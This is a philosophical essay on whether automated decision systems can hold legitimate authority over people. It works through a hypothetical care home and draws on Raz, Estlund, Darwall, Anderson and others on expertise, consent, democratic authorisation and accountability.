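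Raz conceded that the value of conforming to reason and the value of using one's own judgement may be too different for either to outweigh the other, in which case it is undetermined whether someone is subject to the authority. If the improved system beat Mrs Pell by five decisions on visitors instead of one, we still couldn't tell from the theory whether that was enough.

Cyr goes further than Raz. He argues that for some decisions, being right matters less than being made by us, by a responsible moral agent, or by someone who takes their meaning seriously instead of treating them as operational questions. He calls the authorities suited to such decisions "existential" and the others "functional", and he thinks a decision's kind depends on how people treat it, not on its nature. His account covers group decisions, which fit awkwardly into Raz's condition about deciding for oneself. When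 a resident of Marsh Lane dies, for example, the others might want to decide together how to mark the death. They could reasonably object to a system designing the ceremony, even if it might design a kinder one than they would.

### Whose reasons does the system serve?

Many current systems would have trouble satisfying the dependence thesis even if they judged well. Amazon reportedly tolerated wrongful dismissals because doing so saved money, which was a reason for Amazon but not for its drivers. A detention program that cannot recommend release doesn't take into account a detainee's reasons for going home. Employment is less clear, because someone who takes a job acquires some reason to help the business do well. An efficient shift pattern can therefore serve reasons the worker really has, though those reasons don't extend to everything that would help the business.

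A system can also fail in this respect by accident. Cyr mentions wrongly coded rules, biased training data, correlations with no causal basis, and missing data, as when a system has records of people who use public assistance but not of people with private insurance. He also asks what the system has been trained to optimise. If the system at Marsh Lane has been trained to reduce falls, its directives rest on one of Mr Dunne's reasons and leave out most of the others.

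A defender of machine authority can reply that a better system would avoid these faults. That seems right, but the dependence thesis may raise a deeper difficulty, depending on how one reads it. Kirby takes it to require that directives come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the relevant reasons. A program that has found a pattern in sleep records may produce the right waking time without attempting this. On Himma's looser wording, an authority has to be the source of directives that reflect the balance of reasons, which a machine could achieve by being accurate. Since the point of the service conception is to help people act on their reasons, the looser reading is probably the fairer one to apply to machines.

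### Why not treat the directive as advice?

Himma accepts that other people sometimes know better, but he doubts that this is a good reason to let their word replace one's own judgement. His doctor, who knows far more about his health than he does, tells him to eat more fruit and vegetables. He can benefit from her knowledge by giving her opinion great weight, while staying free to act on his own assessment. His general principle is that people should give directives great weight, rather than treat them as pre-emptive, if this secures the advantages of following them without a loss of autonomy. He thinks patients with cancer or AIDS act sensibly when they check their physicians' advice against recent research, because the physician is often a generalist who can't keep up with every field.

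Mrs Pell's compromise is a reply to this. She gave the system great weight, following it on four decisions out of five, and made eight fewer right decisions than if she had followed it every time. Himma could answer that his principle never recommended the compromise, since it applies only to people who can secure the advantages by weighing, and she couldn't. He grants that second-guessing may be so harmful where the gap in competence is wide that it is reasonable to treat the expert's word as pre-emptive. He denies only that this is the normal case, and admits that how often it arises is an empirical question.

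The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can tell when an authority has made a mistake. A patient with one disease and months to read about it often can. A resident who learns from a screen that her walk has moved to three o'clock has very little information to judge by. An operator could change that by showing her the system's reasons. Suppose that, with an explanation, Mrs Pell again overrides the system on 20 decisions but is now right on 13 of them. Her total rises to 85 − 7 + 13, or 91, which is better than following it on everything. In that case the system ought to advise her rather than direct her. A claim to authority for a system therefore has to show that it does better than the resident does with its advice, as well as better than she does on her own.

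Himma's second objection does not depend on the numbers. He argues that even if Mrs Pell is justified in accepting the system as an authority, it does not follow that the system has a right to rule her. A familiar kind of example is a friend who is much better with money than you are. You would be richer at seventy if you did whatever she told you with your savings. If you decide to buy a boat against her instructions, you are being foolish, but it seems odd to call you disobedient, and she certainly may not move the money out of your account to stop you.

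Raz could reply that it may matter that you run your own finances yourself, in which case the independence condition explains why your friend has no authority. That reply covers a lot of people, but not someone who hates dealing with money and would be glad never to think about it again. The friend still seems to have no authority over him until he asks her to take charge. Raz also said that his two conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations may matter. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that better judgement is enough.

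The boldest reply is to accept the conclusion. For Raz, having authority over someone means there is sufficient reason for that person to have duties at your say-so. If you would do best to treat your friend's word as final, then she has authority over your savings in that sense, and it sounds strange only because we imagine her enforcing it. But the word "duty" makes this hard to accept. Kirby notes that, for Raz, a duty created by an authority's command is in some sense owed to the authority. But if the savings were meant for your children, buying the boat might wrong them, but it wouldn't wrong your friend. Stephen Darwall's explanation is that superior judgement doesn't give anyone the standing to demand obedience.

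### Experts and bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point against government by experts, which Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls "epistocracy". The critique *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for epistocracy in three steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two steps. Estlund thinks neither denial is conclusive and attacks the third step instead. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but holds that this leaves open who should rule. The expert may be correct, he says, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

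Expertise does not confer authority by itself, and Estlund thinks that whatever connects the two must be something people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers a proposal to give economists more political power. He thinks it would be unjustified to expect everyone to accept economists' rule, even if they do know best, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they do. Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan is right that a majority needs a justification too. But Estlund can agree, since he says in Cato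 Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that the question of what makes someone the boss is not rhetorical and that some bosses can answer it.

One possible answer is Raz's theory that an expert becomes the boss of people who would do better by following her directions, on matters where doing better is what counts. Estlund would presumably ask whether reasonable people could dispute who does better. Raz was not much troubled by such disputes. Kirby quotes him as saying that Nazis and religious extremists, who object to governments on principle, are "the people we need a government to control". This is a good reply about people who threaten others, but it is little help to the company that runs Marsh Lane, because nobody needs protection from Mr Dunne, who would rather risk a fall than miss the dawn.

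The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports a different reply, from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He agrees that expertise is not a sufficient reason to give someone power over others, but argues that incompetence is a reason to deny people such power, and so uninformed and irrational voters should not have the vote. In an institution, the alternative to letting the system make a decision is often to leave it to a manager, not to the resident. A manager who sets forty people's timetables badly has power over others, so Brennan's argument gives a reason to take that power away from her. It gives no reason to take away Mr Dunne's control over his own mornings, since he is deciding only for himself.

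Removing a bad manager also leaves open who should replace her, so Estlund's question comes up again about the system, though it is easier to answer for some decisions than for others. If the company is already entitled to set a bath rota, it can choose whichever method produces the better rota, and there is a strong case for using a system that does this more accurately than the manager. But a more accurate system doesn't entitle the company to decide when Mr Dunne may go outdoors if the company never had that right.

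### Can the governed know that the system judges better?

Raz also required that people subject to an authority be able to know that it meets the conditions. Otherwise their belief in it would be haphazard, and they couldn't rely on it to help them act on their reasons. They need not have investigated, but they must be able to find this out through an inquiry of reasonable length, given how much is at stake.

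Placani doubts that better judgement could often give a machine the right to direct people. She first distinguishes believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. You may believe that a tall ladder is stable but refuse to climb it until you have checked. You can also act on an assumption without believing it. She argues that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but no reason to believe that it is. A defender of Raz can reply that, on his theory, legitimacy consists mostly in being worth treating as binding, so a reason to treat an authority as binding is already most of the reason needed to believe it legitimate. That reply seems adequate, but her other points are harder to answer.

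One problem is that Raz never fully explains "right reason", the standard for judging whether an authority has improved anything. People with different values will apply it differently, so they may disagree about whether an authority meets it. Another problem, which she takes from Margaret Martin, is that two parts of the theory seem to conflict. People are supposed to assess whether following the authority helps them conform better to reason, but the pre-emption thesis bars them from acting on the reasons they would use to assess this.

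The second of these problems has a fairly good solution, which is to check the authority's record instead of each directive. Mrs Pell can follow the system all month and review the results at the end, just as a newspaper can review a judge's decisions without reopening any of the cases. Cyr imagines someone objecting to demands for transparency on the ground that nobody should have to go behind an authority to check its reasons. Raz's theory supports that objection when it comes to obeying a directive, but not when it comes to deciding whether to have the authority in the first place. (Cyr's own answer is that procedural fairness may require an explanation anyway.)

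But people can check a system's record only if they have access to it. Nobody at Marsh Lane can tell Mr Dunne why the garden door opens at eight. If the vendor also keeps its performance data private, he couldn't establish that the system makes better judgements about his mornings than he does. By Raz's own requirement, the system would then have no authority over him, even if it were extremely accurate. The vendor might not have to publish its code to meet this requirement. Few patients can follow a surgeon's reasoning, and they sensibly rely on the surgeon's results and on what other people tell them. A resident with dementia might rely on her daughter's inquiry in the same way.

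It is less clear whether Mr Dunne must believe that the system meets the conditions. Kirby finds two answers in Raz's work. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz writes that people can reliably conform to authority only if they have reliable beliefs about who has it, and he stresses that people's own judgement directs them to recognise an authority. Elsewhere he holds that a government can have authority over citizens who will never accept its justification because they are mistaken about what is good. Kirby argues that Raz can't hold both views. If belief is necessary, a resident escapes the system's authority whenever he sincerely doubts it, even for bad reasons. If it isn't, he may be bound by a system that he sincerely thinks is wrong about him, and his own judgement no longer leads him to obey.

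Kirby considers a compromise, on which it is enough that people could reach the belief through inquiry. He rejects it because long inquiry into deep moral questions, such as abortion, has only entrenched the disagreement. This problem is more serious for the garden door than for bath times. A month of records might get everyone to agree on bath times, but Mr Dunne and the company could agree on every fact about falls and still disagree about whether seeing the dawn is worth the risk.

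### From average accuracy to one resident

Developers usually measure accuracy over a population, but the normal justification thesis concerns particular people. Suppose the vendor truthfully reports that the system is right 85% of the time across the forty residents. It could be right 90% of the time for thirty-six of them and 40% for the other four. Mr Dunne may well be one of the four, because his habits are unlike those of the people in the data.

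The system's average accuracy is of some use to him. If he knew nothing that set him apart from the other residents, it would be his best estimate of how well the system would do for him. People often take medicines on this sort of evidence. But he does know some things that set him apart, and the more relevant they are, the less useful the average is to him.

Better evidence would come from his own case. For a few months, he and the system could each record their choices before anyone acted, and someone could compare them later. Only the disagreements would matter, and small numbers would still be a problem. When Mrs Pell and the system disagreed on 20 decisions, the system was right on 14. If the two were equally good at such decisions, the system would do at least that well by luck about 6% of the time. On the ten decisions about visitors, their scores allow at most six disagreements,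 and luck would produce a result as favourable to her between 6% and 11% of the time. Someone who searched through enough subjects would soon find one like that by chance. Mrs Pell's claim to judge her visitors better rests less on the tally than on her knowledge of things about them that the system has no record of.

Also, nobody sees what would have happened if she had taken the other option. Doctors sometimes deal with this by running a trial on a single patient, who alternates between a drug and a placebo. Mr Dunne could live by the system's timetable one week and his own the next, and compare how he slept and felt. This would work for sleep and mood, which vary from day to day, but not for a broken hip, which might happen once in ten years or never. For rare and serious harms, he would have to rely on evidence about other people, and the company's argument for locking the door rests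 mainly on such harms.

Any such evidence also goes out of date. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, moved to a newer model within months of the opening, and one model's record is weak evidence of how well its successor will decide. The resident may also get worse at deciding, because automation can degrade people's skills and make them complacent, as Cyr warns. If Mrs Pell follows the system for three years, she might get only 55 decisions right by herself, down from 70, and the system's lead would double from 15 to 30 without any improvement in the system. A fair test would compare the system with how well she decided before she began following it, or how well she could decide again after some practice.

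## Does it matter that the governed never agreed?

Suppose the system at Marsh Lane makes better decisions than anyone in the building, and its records prove it. Mr Dunne could still complain that nobody asked him. Stone and Mittelstadt look to theories of the state for answers to this kind of complaint. A government might be entitled to its power because the governed consented to it, because it can give them reasons that all of them could accept, or because they had an equal share in authorising it. Stone and Mittelstadt don't expect one answer to suit every automated system. A gym that plans workouts with software may need only its members' consent, but a prison needs something else.

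### Consent

If someone gives up some freedom because he thinks it is in his interest, the power he creates over himself is an extension of his own choice. But his consent must be informed, meaning he knows enough to make a considered decision, and voluntary, meaning he has reasonable alternatives. When Mr Dunne signed the admission papers, his consent was not informed, and since he signed from a hospital bed, it was probably not voluntary either.

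People often don't know that an automated system is in use. UnitedHealth's plan documents did not mention one, and neither did Luna's job advertisement. Operators could solve this part of the problem by telling people.

Explaining how a system works is harder. Some models have millions of interdependent features, and Stone and Mittelstadt expect that part of the public will never understand these models well enough to give meaningful consent, however much explanations improve. They add that an informed person arguably also needs to know what data the developers used and how the operator built the system into the rest of its work.

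This may be too demanding. Patients can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, provided they know what it is for and what could go wrong. Mr Dunne likewise needs no statistics to understand that a program decides when the garden door opens, that it gives most weight to preventing falls, and that nobody in the building can explain its choices. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper about government by algorithm, argues that opacity makes power illegitimate only by leading to breaches of people's rights. If that is correct, the company owes Mr Dunne the information he needs to choose, which is much less than a full account of the model.

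Telling people more does not help if they have no real choice. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways this can happen. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk score and the defendant can't take his case to another court. Every provider in a sector may use automated systems. Or an alternative may be out of practical reach, such as a school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away. People with little money have fewer alternatives, so by this standard they will more often be under illegitimate power, which is an unwelcome result but may be true.

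Prisoners have no choice. Even if breaking the law counts as accepting the risk of prison, that would at most justify the sentence, not whatever software runs the prison wing, and people awaiting trial may have broken no law. Some patients can consent to an automated treatment plan, such as those choosing a physiotherapist, but a patient who arrives unconscious cannot. Consenting to an operation also doesn't mean consenting to a program that decides how soon the patient must give up her bed.

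Workers also differ in how well they can consent. An applicant who has three other offers and knows that an AI runs the shop can consent to work for Luna about as well as anyone consents to a boss, but a driver who depends on one delivery app for the rent cannot give the same consent to the app. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate systems that make less consequential decisions. For Mr Dunne, that might cover an optional program that recommends books, but not one that locks the doors.

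The company could reply that Mr Dunne has agreed by staying. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) distinguishes explicit consent from tacit and hypothetical consent, and staying is supposed to be tacit consent. David Hume objected to this argument in 1748 that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on board, though others carried him onto the ship asleep and he would have to leap into the ocean to leave. Mr Dunne could leave Marsh Lane more safely than that, but he is eighty-three, has a bad hip, and would need somewhere to go.

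### Can authority exist with consent, or without it?

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that even perfect consent would not make authority legitimate. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argues that people have a primary obligation to be autonomous, which means taking responsibility for their actions by deciding for themselves what they ought to do. An autonomous person may do what he is told, but not because he was told to, whereas authority requires him to do it for that reason. On this view, if Mr Dunne freely agreed to obey the timetable, he would only have given up his autonomy. Wolff found one solution in theory, a direct democracy in which every law needs everyone's vote, so that each person obeys only himself. Software could easily poll the forty people at Marsh Lane every night, but they would rarely all agree.

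A good reply to Wolff starts from promises. Someone who promises to help a friend move house on Saturday goes because she promised, even if something slightly better comes up. Few people would say she has lost her autonomy, since she chose to make the promise and remains responsible for keeping it. Agreeing to follow a timetable for a month could be much the same. (On Raz's theory, following an authority can itself be the best way to act on one's own reasons.) But the reply about promises doesn't help a company whose residents never promised anything. Wolff's argument also applies equally to human managers and software, so it gives Mr Dunne no reason to prefer a human manager.

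David Estlund suggests that people can sometimes come under an authority they have refused, an idea he calls normative consent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger, Joe, to help the injured. Joe refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks that because it was wrong of Joe to refuse, his refusal has no effect, and he is under her authority as if he had agreed. Most people already believe that consent given under threat can be void, and Estlund proposes that a refusal can also be void if it is wrong to refuse.

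This could give an automated system some authority. In a fire at Marsh Lane, the software might be the only thing tracking both the smoke and the residents, and it might direct those who can walk to one staircase so that staff can carry others down the second. A resident who refused would put lives at risk. A resident who wants her turn with the bath hoist but won't accept any rota is also treating the others unfairly. But Mr Dunne does nothing wrong by refusing to let a company decide whether he sees the dawn. It is also not obviously wrong to accept a rota from the manager and refuse the same rota from a machine, so the company would have to show that refusing this particular authority is wrong.

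Estlund also has to explain why a wrongful refusal is void when it concerns authority but not when it concerns property. It may be wrong for a rich man to refuse money to a hospital that badly needs it, but the hospital doesn't come to own his money because of that. A simpler explanation of the plane case, which needs no imaginary consent, is that Joe has a duty to help the injured and can do so effectively only by following the person coordinating the effort. This explanation would give the software about the same authority in a fire as Estlund's does, and no more authority over the garden.

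### Reasons that everyone could accept

Residents who have not consented might still be owed a justification they could accept. John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if its holder uses it in accordance with a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Reasonable people, in Rawls's sense, propose rules they would accept themselves and recognise that others can disagree on hard questions without being foolish or wicked. A justification must therefore rely on public reasons, such as equal rights, common sense and uncontroversial science, rather than one group's religious or moral doctrine. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a proposal by Reuben Binns, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, to use public reasons when the operator of a system and the people it affects disagree.

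Public reasons can rule some things out. The owner of Marsh Lane couldn't use them to defend opening the garden only to residents who share his religion. But they often fail to select one option from those that remain. Stone and Mittelstadt's main example is a program that predicts whether defendants will offend again. A false positive is someone whom the program wrongly predicts will reoffend, and a false negative is someone whom it wrongly predicts will not. (They seem to attach the labels the other way round, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

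Suppose that a court deals with 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would reoffend if released. It can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Detained | Detained who would not have reoffended | Released who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Lenient | 150 | 50 | 100 |

Changing from the cautious setting to the lenient one spares 100 people a pointless detention, but 50 more people go free and reoffend. Reasonable people who all accept that liberty and safety matter could still disagree about which setting to choose. They may weigh the two differently, or differ about what detention does to someone's job, family and mental health. Rawls limited his test mainly to constitutional essentials because he thought public reasons could settle most questions of that kind, and he did not expect the same of more detailed policies.

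Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they accept that some systems may have become part of the basic structure of society, to which Rawls meant his test to apply. Public reasons may also justify more in a group whose members already share many beliefs, as in some professions. Surgeons might agree on how an automated system should order a waiting list for operations. Monks in a monastery, one of Goffman's total institutions, might agree on even more. Agreement seems less likely at Marsh Lane, where residents have little in common except their need for care.

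### Equal influence

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation than about consent or public reason, because it doesn't require anyone to be persuaded. People who cannot agree can still vote. They accept that living together always restricts people's freedom, but object to some people making decisions for others. Democracy addresses this by giving everyone equal influence, meaning the same capacity to affect the outcome. Stone and Mittelstadt don't promise that the outcomes will be fairer.

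People can have equal influence without voting on everything. Drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that representatives are acceptable if people choose them in fair elections, bind them to the policies they campaigned on, and can challenge what they do afterwards. Voters also don't have to settle technical questions. Parliaments authorise insurers to sell policies and set premiums, subject to rules about capital and discrimination, without setting any individual premium. A legislature could similarly decide what a care home may use scheduling software for and leave the statistics to engineers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting affected people choose the norms an AI follows with leaving the choice to moral experts, and suggest that neither may be sufficient alone.

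The comparison with insurance works only if someone can tell policy from technical detail. At Marsh Lane, the weight the engineer gave to preventing falls looks like a technical setting, but for Mr Dunne it is the most important decision in the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who warn that public agencies can end up making rules by revising a model instead of asking for public comment. Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its policy through software when it stopped its risk program from recommending release. Democratic authorisation would therefore have to cover later changes to important settings as well as the first decision to use the system.

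Real democracies also give rich and well-connected people more influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect vote can still confer some of it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates legitimacy on a four-step scale that considers both democratic authorisation and public reasoning. Secret commercial criteria are enough for a rating of "strained". The lowest rating, "failing", is for private actors who exercise government-like authority without any democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. Whether Marsh Lane is in that category depends on whether locking someone's door at night counts as government-like authority, which is probably how it feels to the person inside.

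### Who should have the vote inside an institution?

Stone and Mittelstadt write mostly about citizens and legislatures. Inside an institution, the result may depend on who counts as a voter. Suppose Marsh Lane is in a district of 50,000 voters. The public helps pay for care, and many of them may need it one day. But if the whole district voted on the garden door, the residents would cast fewer than one in a thousand of the votes.

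The public's claim to authority is strongest in a prison. It pays for the prison, relies on it for protection, and has decided through its legislature what to punish. These are good reasons for the public to control who goes to prison and for how long, but weaker reasons for it to set daily routines, such as when the lights go out. Prisoners live with those routines all day, and some have shown they can help set them. At Auburn prison in New York, the reformer Thomas Mott Osborne worked with prisoners from 1913 to set up the Mutual Welfare League, whose elected delegates took on part of the prison's discipline.

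Staff have to carry out a system's instructions, and they know things about safety that neither inmates nor the public do. That entitles them to a say over their own work. If they could also outvote inmates on how inmates live, the vote would mostly confirm the power staff already have. It therefore seems better to divide the decisions. The public could set the limits, inmates could decide the matters that mostly affect them, and staff could decide how to organise their shifts. Some decisions would still be hard to assign. For example, if the garden is open at four in the morning, someone has to be on duty, so staff would need a say in that decision too.

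Even the right voters could treat Mr Dunne badly. If only the residents voted on when to open the garden door, he might lose by thirty-nine votes to one. Voting is a good way to settle things that people have to decide together, such as the order of baths. But the door needn't open at the same time for everybody, so a vote would give Mr Dunne's neighbours a decision about his mornings that he could have made himself.

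### Employers' unelected power

Most workers have no vote on their employer's rules. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that this makes many workplaces a kind of dictatorship. She holds that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if the people under it have no say in how it is run and no standing to demand an explanation. Defenders of employers usually respond that workers can quit, which Anderson likens to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

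The economist Tyler Cowen, in a response printed in the same book, argues that competition for workers limits how badly employers can treat them. This is a fair point about skilled workers in a strong labour market, but it is less convincing about Amazon's Flex drivers, because former managers said the company could easily replace them.

Anderson wants workers to have some voice in the government of their workplaces, though not necessarily the power to elect every manager. German law offers an example of how this could apply to software. Works councils, which employees elect, share in decisions about introducing devices that monitor employees' conduct or performance. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Employees have not individually consented to the software, but their employer can't impose it without the approval of the council or the board.

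### Does automation need new authorisation?

Stone and Mittelstadt treat an employer's lawful power to hire and fire as already legitimate. If Anderson is right, that power always needed more than the law to make it legitimate. Replacing a foreman with a program would then continue an existing problem of authorisation without adding a new one.

Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs new authorisation, but for a different reason. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) offers five objections to giving more people a part in more decisions about AI. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he holds that AI creates no new demand for legitimation because institutions either use it in systems that are already coercive or use it without making coercion more pervasive. For example, courts were detaining people and care homes were locking their doors before either used software for risk scores or scheduling.

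Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new relation of power, such as the one between defendants and the company behind COMPAS, needs legitimating regardless of the amount of coercion. The reply is persuasive about COMPAS, but it seems to cover too many cases. If Marsh Lane hires a new manager, the residents also enter a relation with a new party, and hardly anyone thinks this requires a new act of authorisation.

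The difference is probably that the original authorisation covers the new manager. Whoever licensed the home expected it to employ managers and could hold it responsible for what they did. It is doubtful whether that licence also covers an outside vendor who sets the balance between safety and freedom for hundreds of homes at once. Himmelreich's doubt seems correct for a program that only copies out the manager's own timetable. He does not object to every kind of public control, since he suggests that democratic control of AI should go through existing legislatures and regulators. Stone and Mittelstadt support this suggestion, despite their disagreement with him.

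### Constitutions for AI

A more ambitious proposal would have citizens write the principles that AI systems follow. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of writing a set of principles and training its models to follow them. He accepts that published principles make a system easier to debate, but objects that a private company chose them. He would have each country write its own constitution for AI and require every frontier model used there to follow it, whether its operator was public or private.

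Abiri's process has four stages. The government would first teach the public about AI, then collect proposals through hearings and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives would write the constitution, partly out of public view so that they could bargain candidly. Finally, the public or an elected body would vote on it. An AI court would hear complaints and publish its rulings, and developers would use these precedents to train later models. The law could enforce the constitution with fines, or with protection from liability for companies that complied.

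Unlike Stone and Mittelstadt, Abiri defines legitimacy as acceptance, the widespread belief that someone exercises power rightfully. By that definition, a constitution could succeed by falsely persuading people that they had shaped it. But if his procedure really lets citizens propose principles and reject the final text, it also gives them some of the equal influence that Stone and Mittelstadt look for.

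He admits that individual decisions would often remain impossible to explain even if everyone knew the principles, and that global companies might not want to adapt their models to each country, especially a small one. A national constitution might also be too general to guide an institution. It might require AI systems to respect the independence of old people, but would be unlikely to specify when to open a garden. Mr Dunne would have had only one vote among millions.

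Marsh Lane could write its own constitution in the same four stages. The company would explain the system to the residents and ask what they wanted. A few residents and staff would then draft principles, and the residents would vote on them. Such exercises can easily be hollow. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a forum post, argues that the usual proposals for democratising AI are superficial and can create an appearance of equality without changing anything important. A simple test at Marsh Lane would be to ask what the company would have to do if the residents voted no.

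### What would a people lose if a machine ruled it well?

All of these proposals assume that people have a claim to take part in decisions, even when a machine would make better ones. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, suggests one possible reason. He considers rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or together, and argues that the most popular objections to rule by the wise do not apply to it. But he thinks rule by the wise has a deeper fault, which he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. It gives a people too little opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement.

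If one country's citizens argue for decades and finally vote to abolish the death penalty, and an AI abolishes it overnight in another, both countries have stopped executing people, but only the first has done something for which its people deserve credit as a people. The second country's citizens probably deserve credit for choosing a good ruler, but not for the decisions it made afterward.

The argument doesn't carry over easily to a hospital. Most patients stay only a few days and don't build a record together. The staff do, since they work together for years, and they may be proud of how they shared out scarce beds in an epidemic. But their job is to serve the patients. If a machine would share out the beds better, a patient who might die under the staff's plan can reasonably refuse to bear that risk for the sake of the staff's achievement. The argument works better for choices with several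 acceptable answers, such as how a hospice remembers its dead, because little is lost by letting people decide.

In a prison, the argument could apply to both prisoners and citizens. Prisoners who learn to settle their own disputes, as some did at Auburn, achieve something they would miss if software settled every dispute for them. They may need the opportunity more than most people, because many will later have to live without anyone scheduling their day. A country's treatment of its prisoners is also part of its moral record, and citizens who reformed the prisons themselves would have more to be proud of than citizens who left the matter to a humane machine. But the prisoners would suffer while the citizens tried. Someone locked in a cell for twenty-two hours a day has good reason to want a machine that could run the prison decently now.

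## Can a machine answer for its orders to those who must obey them?

A prisoner who would rather live under a humane machine than a bad governor will still sometimes think the machine has wronged him. If a governor wronged him, he could demand her reasons, blame her, and perhaps get her dismissed. It is less clear what he could demand of software. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall would say that this affects whether the prisoner has to obey at all, because Darwall thinks authority exists only between parties who can hold each other to account.

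### Standing to give orders

Darwall's best-known example, from *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), is a man standing on your foot. Telling him that it hurts gives him a reason to move, but it gives the same reason to anyone who could pull him off. You can also demand that he move. The demand gives him a further reason only because you have the standing to make it. You also treat him as someone who can recognise that standing and must answer to you if he stays put. Darwall thinks practical authority always works like this demand. It also leaves the person receiving an order free to make claims in return, starting by asking what entitles you to give it.

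Raz's service conception has no such requirement, since on his view legitimacy depends mainly on whether people do better by following the authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that doing better is the wrong kind of reason. If somebody offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the earth is flat, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, Mrs Pell may have an excellent reason to treat the system's word as final, but that wouldn't show that she owes it obedience. Darwall agrees with Raz that real directives replace some of a person's own reasons, but he thinks they do so because the person is accountable for complying.

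Raz's defenders can say that the comparison assumes what it is supposed to prove. On Raz's theory, an authority's standing depends largely on what people gain by following it, whereas the shape of the earth doesn't depend on what people gain from their beliefs about it. To answer them, Darwall needs a case in which people would benefit from following someone who plainly has no authority.

Darwall gives the example of a financial expert. He would provide best for his retirement by doing whatever she told him, but she couldn't order him to buy a pension. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, explains that Raz agreed the expert lacked this authority but denied that his theory implied she had it. Once she has named the right fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose. An instruction that only reports an expert's opinion therefore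 carries no practical authority. Raz contrasted such instructions with ones that coordinate people or fix a vague boundary.

This answer meets the counterexample to Raz's theory, but it also removes much of the authority the theory seemed to give the system at Marsh Lane. The system keeps its authority over the bath rota, because until it issues a rota there is no fact about who goes first. When it tells Mrs Pell to walk before lunch, it is only reporting what would be best for her. She can believe the report and go for her walk, and she will get as many decisions right as she would by obeying. So even on Raz's own reply, the system seems to be only an adviser on most personal matters.

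Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, builds on Raz but agrees with Darwall that the standing to command needs its own justification. A stranger who tells a smoker to stop may be right about the smoker's health, but the smoker can still ask what right the stranger has to tell him so. To command someone is to demand that she defer to you, and it is often sensible to defer to people who have no right to demand it. Adams doesn't think the deference is owed to the person giving the command. This might appeal to a defender of machine authority, because Mr Dunne's daughter could then be bound by the visiting rule without wronging the software if she broke it.

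But Adams also requires the authority to be trustworthy, and he distinguishes being under authority from merely relying on someone. Kant's neighbours could plan their day around his regular walk without his knowing that they did. When someone obeys a command, both sides know that she has entrusted herself to the one who gave it. Residents can rely on the software as the neighbours relied on Kant, but it is doubtful whether current software knows they are depending on it, in the sense that would make letting them down a betrayal.

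### Blame, shame and companies

Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, could at least talk as if it were accountable, and it admitted its mistake over the May schedule more candidly than many managers would have. But only Andon Labs could be fined for the mistake, not Luna.

People who complain usually want several things, and a machine's lack of feelings prevents only some of them. They want the decision corrected, which software can do. They want it not to happen again, and an engineer who changes the program may prevent that more reliably than a reprimand would. They may want money, which the operator can pay. They also want whoever made the decision to see that she treated them badly and to feel bad about it, which a machine can't do. A manager who refuses Mr Dunne his visitor has to walk past him at breakfast, and knowing this may make her more careful when she decides the evening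 before.

Still, shame can't be a condition of authority, because a judge who never feels any can give binding orders. We would be right to rely on appeals and the threat of removal to restrain him. Darwall's view requires someone who can recognise a claim and hold herself to it, which doesn't obviously require shame. If a future machine could do this, his view would give no reason to exclude it for being a machine.

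Courts and companies pose a stronger challenge to Darwall's view. A court can't feel shame, and its order binds people even after the judge who made it has died. Companies direct millions of workers, although, as the eighteenth-century judge Lord Thurlow reportedly complained, they have no body to punish and no soul to condemn. If courts and companies can hold authority without being persons in the ordinary sense, perhaps a machine can too.

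The comparison with courts and companies is a good one, but it matters how they answer for what they do. A court answers through judges who give reasons and other judges who hear appeals. A company has money to lose and directors whom a court can question. A legislature could give an automated system similar features, such as a fund to pay claims and an office to hear complaints. If people staffed the office, the system would be part of an institution about as answerable as a company. That would show that an institution can exercise authority through a machine, but not that the machine had any authority by itself.

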